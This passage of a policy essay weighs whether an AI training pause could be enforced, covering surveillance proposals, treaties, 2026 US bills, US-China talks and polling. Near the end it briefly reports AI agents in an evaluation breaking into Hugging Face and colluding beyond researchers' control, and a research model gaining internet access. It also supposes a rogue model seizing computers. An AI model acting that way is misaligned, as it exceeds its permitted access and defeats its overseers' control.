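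Threats of punishment would not stop those few people, so states would need *preventive policing*, the ability to intercept anyone who begins to prepare such an act. Bostrom illustrates an extreme form of it with the "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers, where AI programs look for suspicious behaviour. If they find any, an official watches the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts, and people and AI programs monitor the officials for abuse.

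Bostrom writes that if the system cost $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP, and savings on ordinary crime might more than pay for it. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that is about $1.1 trillion a year, which was below 1 per cent of world output only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. He does not estimate what the system would cost, only what share of GDP it would take if the price fell to $140.

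He does not conclude that governments should build it, because he leaves most of the arguments against surveillance out of his paper. But he warns that building it would take years, while a new danger might come with only days of notice. Governments could therefore prepare the system and leave most of it switched off, although he admits that this makes tyranny easier. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely watched companies synthesise DNA for customers so that nobody would need a synthesis machine at home. The equivalent for AI would be renting computing power from large data centres instead of owning powerful cards.

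### What carries over to home training

Home training resembles easy nukes in that the equipment is already common and the method is easy to copy. But Bostrom says the feasibility of preventive policing depends on how long the dangerous act takes, whether others can observe it, and whether it looks different from permitted behaviour. Home training takes months, which makes it easier to police in that respect than a bomb someone can make in an afternoon. However, it is hard to observe and to distinguish from permitted computer use. A freedom tag might record the owner typing the command that starts the run, but after that the computer would look like millions of others in use.

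Unlike someone who sets out to destroy a city, someone who trains a forbidden AI may want money or fame, or may believe the system is safe. The threat of prison deters such people more effectively, but there are many more of them. Bostrom himself puts a race to build superintelligence in a separate category, in which powerful groups have strong incentives to take risks with everyone's safety.

In the easy nukes case, hundreds of people would have to use bombs before civilisation fell. A world where a single home-trained AI could cause a catastrophe would be closer to another of his examples, in which a team of five semi-skilled people can spend a year making a disease that kills billions. He thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years in that world. But a disease spreads by itself, whereas a new AI model starts as one copy on one graphics card. To do comparable harm, it would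 have to get hold of many more computers or persuade people to help it, which would give others a chance to stop it.

Political support for enforcing a pause could also be harder to win. Bostrom expects people to accept extreme surveillance after bombs have destroyed a few cities, but he writes that without such clear evidence the will to act "may never materialize". A pause would have to be enforced without that evidence, because it is meant to prevent the disaster that would provide it.

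The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and he warned against basing policy on unlikely extreme cases. His first objection is weaker for AI, where researchers have measured how quickly training gets cheaper. But those measurements concern test scores, and nobody has a similar series for the harm one person can do with a model trained at home.

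### Coercing states outside the agreement

Even perfect policing at home would not be enough if people could train the same system abroad. Bostrom argues that when one malicious act could kill billions, the world cannot tolerate a single state that refuses to monitor its citizens, even if it refuses out of respect for privacy. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

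The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on ordinary pressure, such as sanctions and visa bans, and allows its members to disrupt the development of superintelligence elsewhere if necessary. Yudkowsky went further in his TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). He wanted governments to track every graphics processor sold and to fear war between nations less than violations of the moratorium. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

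The threat of attack makes sense against a data centre, which takes a long time to build, can't be moved and has an owner whom a government can stop. Other countries can name the site, set a deadline and attack only if the government ignores it. The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it had begun to operate. Even that attack had mixed results, because Iraq then started a larger, more secret programme to enrich uranium.

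If the violator is a household, other countries have no obvious target to bomb. Foreign intelligence agencies would have to find one computer among hundreds of millions, and an attack would kill the residents and probably their neighbours. By then the owner might have sent copies of the model elsewhere. Other countries could threaten the government instead, but it may not know about the violation. Although a government can promise to stop building a data centre, it can't honestly promise that none of its citizens is training a model at home. The threat would become a demand that it police them more closely, with its enemies deciding whether it had done enough.

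Yudkowsky's moratorium would lower its limit on training compute over time. If it lasted long enough, the limit would cover computers this small, and airstrikes would no longer help enforce it.

### Whether a long pause needs a police state

Matthew Barnett's argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* combines these domestic and international demands in the following steps.

1. A country that developed advanced AI would become enormously rich, perhaps richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined.
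2. Every government therefore has a strong incentive to break a pause.
3. Stopping them all for long enough probably takes a world government, and creating one may require war against countries that refuse to join.
4. As training gets cheaper, this government must also control private groups, individuals and the researchers whose ideas make training cheaper still.
5. For more than a few decades, it can plausibly do that only by running a global police state.

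Barnett supports the second and third steps by comparing AI with tax havens. Governments would collect more revenue if every country taxed capital at a reasonable rate, but a country that sets a low rate attracts money from the others. Governments have repeatedly tried and failed to eliminate tax havens, and the rewards for defecting on AI would be much larger.

The comparison shows how hard it is to get every country to cooperate, but cooperation on tax has not failed completely. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinational companies. Becoming a tax haven also doesn't endanger a country's own citizens. A government convinced that advanced AI would kill its citizens would have no reason to build it, however rich it expected to become. Barnett's second step therefore assumes that some governments will doubt the danger, as he did. That assumption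 is reasonable, and a single such government with enough computers may be able to break the pause.

Barnett's fifth step is the weakest, because governments could prevent most home training without watching anyone at home if all powerful cards ran only approved programs. This would still require nearly worldwide control over chip manufacturing, but that is far less than a police state. The step is much more convincing if unrestricted cards are already everywhere when home training becomes possible.

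He worried that the damage would outlast the pause. He wrote that East and West Germans, who had similar political cultures before the country was divided, still vote differently decades after reunification. He would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the evidence fell far short of that. Belrose opposed a pause because she thought governments would probably fail to establish an effective one, and that if they succeeded, the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think AI development on its present course creates more.

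### Weak treaties and partial enforcement

Alexander thought it "silly to worry about world dictatorships". In *Pause For Thought* he wrote that global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or they don't work, and he gave the Kyoto agreement on climate change as an example. Many people dislike AI enough to support a ban, but he expected them to stop supporting it once it interfered with their laptops or gaming computers. Manheim argued in the same debate that most treaties do some good but fall short of their goals, and that none so far has led to global tyranny.

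When Stein-Perlman made a similar prediction, Barnett replied that totalitarian governments were common in the twentieth century and that political units have tended to grow larger over time. This history makes a global police state conceivable, but people would still have to choose it, or someone would have to impose it on them, to prevent a danger that many of them doubt. Alexander and Stein-Perlman have the stronger argument. But it offers little comfort to anyone who wants a long pause, because they predict that the pause will end.

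Barnett said his objection counts against an indefinite pause either way, whether as a reason to think it impossible or as a reason to think it harmful. But a government can also enforce a ban imperfectly and still gain time. If N groups a year attempt a dangerous run and the authorities stop a share p of them, the average wait for the first success is

1 / (N × (1 − p)) years.

| Attempts per year | 90% stopped | 99% stopped | 99.9% stopped |
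|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 4 days | 5 weeks | 1 year |

Cutting the number of attempts tenfold lengthens the expected delay as much as cutting the share that escapes detection tenfold. Verified hardware, prison sentences and a strong taboo could all reduce attempts without anyone searching homes. Cheaper training would increase attempts, so a government would have to keep improving its enforcement to maintain the same expected delay. That delay is only an average. With ten attempts a year and 99 per cent of them stopped, the average wait is ten years, but there is about a one in ten chance that someone succeeds in the first year.

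## Whether governments would accept the costs

Governments would have to keep tightening enforcement, which they will do only if they still want the pause. The fifth premise is that they won't still want it unless far more people come to believe that AI threatens humanity's existence, an exception that Alexander allowed in *Pause For Thought*.

That belief has spread since 2023. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others wrote to the US Senate, warning that the leading AI systems could cause a catastrophe and calling the danger "plausibly existential" (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, which are better known for their work on products, elections and marriage. They asked for binding safety standards and independent audits, but did not ask for a pause.

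A pause reduces income, restricts people's liberties, and causes conflict with other states, but these harms may come at different times. A pause that binds only a few companies loses them a great deal of income from the first day but doesn't restrict how anyone else uses their computers. If training later becomes possible at home, the loss of liberty could become the greatest harm. A government may therefore accept the early harms of a pause and still refuse the later ones.

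### The income at stake

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Bloomberg compiled the total, which covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Some of this spending would still be useful if training halted, because the same chips can run existing models for customers. But companies are building on this scale because they expect to sell better models.

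Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists the four largest spenders' plans for 2026, which total about $740 billion. That is a little over 2 per cent of US annual output, although the companies spend some of the money abroad.

Investors already react to the prospect of restrictions. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent to close about 12 per cent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), listed three worries behind the fall: how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. A law that stopped training would presumably cause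 a larger fall, which would also reduce ordinary people's pension savings.

By the usual standards of American regulation, even a very large bill would be worth paying to avoid a small chance of extinction. US agencies value a safety measure at about $13 million for each death it prevents. For 340 million people this comes to $4.4 × 10^15. If a year of pause wasted the whole $740 billion, it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of everyone's death by

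7.4 × 10^11 / 4.4 × 10^15 ≈ 0.00017,

or about one in 6,000. Carlsmith's threshold of 0.1 to 1 percentage point is higher because he counts the people whom safe AI might have saved.

The economic cost of a pause grows the longer it lasts, however. Suppose AI would otherwise add three percentage points a year to economic growth. After a ten-year pause, the economy would be about a quarter smaller than it could have been, and after thirty years almost 60 per cent smaller. These losses are less visible than a fall in share prices because people don't miss income they never had. They matter most if another country is growing at the faster rate.

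The companies that a pause would hurt first are also well organised. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. The people who would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe have much less reason to organise, because each would gain only a little safety. But companies might resist a pause less if it bound all their rivals too. Competitive spending on AI has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, and a pause that applied equally to everyone would let them save money without falling behind.

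### From voluntary rules to a forced withdrawal

The Trump administration spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), it stopped doing so after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, because the model had unprecedented hacking and cyber defence abilities.

In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's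 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

This counts against the simplest version of the fifth premise. A government friendly to the industry took a leading company's main products off the market for nineteen days without needing a new law. However, the order applied to finished models, so Anthropic could keep training new ones. Officials also had to deal with only one company rather than millions of computer owners.

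The government has since added requirements but made it harder for outsiders to judge them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. In November the administration was refusing to disclose details of the testing framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

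### Bills that would slow development

Congress moved more slowly. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a draft that senators were negotiating, which would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws.

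By early December the main proposals were stricter. Hashim and colleagues compare three of them: the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

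The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a pause. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they put into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research. Ordering companies to hold capability growth at zero would amount to a pause, although they would surely challenge the order in court.

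The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost as soon as the act became law, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, it would fall by a factor of 5 to 30 in that time. The act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters of all three proposals will have to start again in the next Congress.

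California may act sooner. On 7 December, state legislators introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). *Analyzing SB 27*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), examines a bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced at the same time. From April 2027, the bill would limit the share of compute that very large developers could use for frontier research and development. It would also bar them from using a newly finished model to automate such research for a set period. The bill does not yet specify the share or the period. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, think it might gain about a year if all goes well.

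Lifland and colleagues' main objection is a small-scale version of the laptop argument. Both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They think methods are probably improving so fast that a new model below that threshold can beat the larger, older models that companies would have to use during a delay of several months. Companies could therefore avoid the delay by doing their research with smaller models.

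David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objects to the same threshold for the opposite reason. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October also sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and Sacks warned that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He has a point that it would cover more companies over time. Matthew Barnett estimates that 10^25 operations cost about $10 million in 2023. If chips have improved 1.4× a year since then, that much computation now costs less than $4 million, which many start-ups can afford. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of dangerous models while covering a growing number of small companies. Lowering it to catch those models would bring in even more small companies.

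The table shows whom each measure covers.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it restricts | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order of June 2026 | ended 1 July | availability of two finished models | Anthropic |
| Executive order of June 2026 | voluntary | nothing; it seeks early access to models | nobody |
| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | release of models, growth in capabilities | frontier developers |
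| MONITOR Act | proposed | release without approval | developers of advanced models |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | proposed | release of models judged dangerous | frontier developers |
| California's SB 27 | introduced | share of compute used for research, early use of new models in research | developers that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research |

None of these measures would affect someone training a model on a few gaming cards, as their sponsors intend. Representative Scott Franklin, who co-sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, praised it for covering only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under SB 27, a start-up could even use a large developer's newest model for AI research without any delay, and Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would reach the large developer.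 Politicians have shown that they might restrict a few very rich companies, but they have not yet had to defend a restriction on their constituents' computers.

### Halting data centre construction

Some of the strongest opposition to AI is about the effects of data centres rather than extinction. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that residents helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents complained mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and land use. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, which Senator Sanders has also proposed.

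These campaigns weaken Alexander's claim that political will depends on arguments about existential risk. They resemble his example of housing in California, where local objections limited building in a way no national ban could have. A long halt to construction would limit the world's stock of AI chips and make that stock easier to monitor.

But local opposition mostly moves data centres elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 because they used so much electricity and land, and began approving them again in 2022. Meanwhile, developers built heavily just across the border in Johor, Malaysia. Moving a data centre satisfies a town that objects to noise, but it defeats the purpose of a pause. A construction freeze also doesn't affect home computers, so it delays dangerous training only while that training still needs large buildings.

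### When companies stopped by themselves

OpenAI has twice halted part of its work. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

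The second halt was easy to end because OpenAI had found a specific fault and could repair it. It was also short enough that OpenAI lost little ground. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, competitors gain an advantage of about 3 per cent in eleven days. OpenAI's halts show that a company can quickly stop and restart large training runs, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a government could keep every company stopped for ten years.

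Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and critics cited the decision in a November statement that called the company unsafe (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). A company that stops alone loses more as its competitors get closer, and a law that bound them all would remove much of this difficulty. Anthropic's draft bill doesn't suggest that the company is eager for a strict law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now.

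### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The third cost, conflict with other states, depends mostly on China. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that there is never a good time for AI diplomacy between the two countries, but that 2026 was much better than 2024. Opinion in Washington did not split neatly along party lines. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, told Semafor he was open to a channel for talks but wanted to see the details, while others thought a dialogue could backfire.

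After another summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should always remain under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

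Nothing the American and Chinese governments have announced would limit training, count chips or admit inspectors. A channel for discussing incidents would still help a future pause, since governments that suspect each other of cheating need a way to ask about it. But MIRI's draft treaty would put each country's inspectors in the other's data centres, and neither government has taken a public step towards that.

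American politicians agree much more readily on denying China chips. In December, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over allegations that the company's chips had reached China through the firm Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of any diversion. Export controls need some of the same tools as a joint pause, such as records of who owns each chip, but they are meant to help the United States win the AI race, not to end it.

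### Unilateral and bilateral pauses

Arguments about China are often confused because one side means a pause by the United States alone and the other means a pause by both countries. Alexander mocked this confusion in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2026). A supporter proposes a negotiated agreement that each country can verify, and an opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead while America pauses alone.

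The supporter argues for talks, saying that China has more reason than the United States to accept a pause because it is behind. The two governments could build the monitoring system first, then agree on a danger sign that would start the pause and safety conditions that would end it. Both could keep running their existing models, which would preserve much of the current business. Alexander had argued in 2023 that a government risks little by opening negotiations, because it can refuse to sign unless enough other countries join.

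When some readers complained that Scott Alexander had made his opponents look stupid, he answered in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* that good objections existed but rarely came up in public debate. Commenters on the blog raised several. One noted that China could agree to stop training while it caught up in chipmaking, then break the agreement from a stronger position. The reply was that China's position is already improving, so it will have less reason to agree in two years than it has now. Both points are sound, and together they suggest that an agreement would have to cover chip factories from the start.

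Another reader thought each government would want to cheat more than it wanted to stop the other from cheating. They might therefore deliberately negotiate weak inspections, which would amount to a "bilateral agreement to defect". Someone answered that even this would slow development, because secret programmes could not sell products or learn from millions of users. But most public safety research would then be limited to old models while the secret ones improved.

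A few campaigners think a unilateral American pause would be better than none, because other countries would lose the frontier research they now copy. Alexander's claim that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause is right about what the main organisations demand, but opponents have some reason to suspect that campaigners would accept one. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might well prefer one country stopping to none.

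The policy writer Dean Ball raised a different challenge, which appeared on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution and was reposted in Society Speaks' *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026). Ball asked what objective the two countries would have to meet before lifting a joint pause, and who would decide that they had met it. A government has to answer these questions before it can estimate the cost, since a thirty-year pause would lose far more income than a two-year one.

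### What voters support

In polls, most Americans favour slowing AI. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked about 2,400 American adults about a pause on certain kinds of AI research. Its report, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), estimated that 51 per cent would support a pause and 25 per cent would oppose it. YouGov had found support of 58 to 61 per cent, depending on the wording, and Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral question explained the difference.

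The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent wanted fast, unregulated development. In December 2026, Hashim and colleagues announced a poll by their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown. A slowdown is a milder demand, since it could mean anything from safety tests to a near-halt.

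Public support for AI rules seems to hold even if they slow development. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, surveyed 3,128 American adults for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025). Eighty per cent preferred rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. But people who don't plan to build AI can't see themselves losing much if it develops slowly. None of these questions covered smaller pensions, a Chinese lead or software that checks what a home computer is doing.

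Polling on climate policy suggests that support for an AI ban might fall if people were asked about the burdens it would impose. In a 2018 poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, 57 per cent of Americans said they would pay an extra $1 a month on their electricity bill to combat climate change, but fewer than a third would pay $10. The AI polls bear out Alexander's view that many people dislike AI enough to support a ban, but they have not tested whether people would still support one if it meant controls on laptops.

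### What would change governments' minds

MIRI hopes that governments will come to see superintelligence as a shared threat. Yudkowsky's book, which Alexander quotes in his dialogue, says the aim is for enough major powers to declare that they are willing to stop, so that no country loses its position by stopping. States would join to protect themselves, as countries with little else in common ally against an invader, and would share an interest in pressuring any country that stayed out. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for this did not yet exist.

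A coalition like this needs leaders who believe in the danger before it has hurt anyone. In 2023, a commenter under *AI pause will likely backfire* thought this would not happen, and compared it to every oil-exporting country agreeing to stop production within ten years because of climate news. The commenter wrote that states do not act against their own interests without evidence. MIRI would answer that stopping a race to build something lethal is in a state's own interest.

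Events since then have moved towards Matthew Barnett's forecast in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He expected that as AI improved, people would call for regulation more often and ask for more of it, and that ideas that sounded absurd in 2023 might become mainstream. Members of Congress now propose to let a regulator limit the growth of AI capabilities, a proposal that would have sounded extreme when the open letter appeared.

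Others expect governments to act only after a disaster. A minor one happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The incident had political effects. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) cited researchers' loss of control over colluding agents as a reason to legislate. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that by mid-September a Republican, Josh Hawley, and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, also mentioned models that hack other companies' systems when she and her colleagues released the bill's outline (Office of Congresswoman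 Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

Five months after the attack, no federal law had followed. An incident that killed people would probably produce a faster and harsher response, but not necessarily a pause. Governments might fix the particular fault, as OpenAI did when it disconnected its training from the internet, or conclude that they needed more powerful AI of their own for defence. Waiting for a disaster also assumes that the first serious one will be small enough to survive. Pausing early is risky too, because voters who see no benefit may refuse a second pause when it is needed.

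Mass unemployment might persuade people who find talk of extinction far-fetched to support a pause. People would experience job losses directly, and the losses could affect voters in every constituency at once. The usual objection is that mass unemployment would come too late. An AI that can replace most office workers can probably also do AI research, and its developer can use it for that immediately, while other employers take years to reorganise. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, with one member of the group giving a median date of May and the others giving dates later that year. On that schedule, the most dangerous systems could exist before unemployment had risen enough to decide an election.

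The objection is weaker if AI takes over a few occupations well before it can do research by itself. Programmers, translators and call-centre workers could then organise while there was still time to pause. But they might demand income support, a tax on automation or a law against replacing staff instead, because a ban on training new models would not help someone who has already lost a job to an existing one. Governments could meet all three demands without restricting training.
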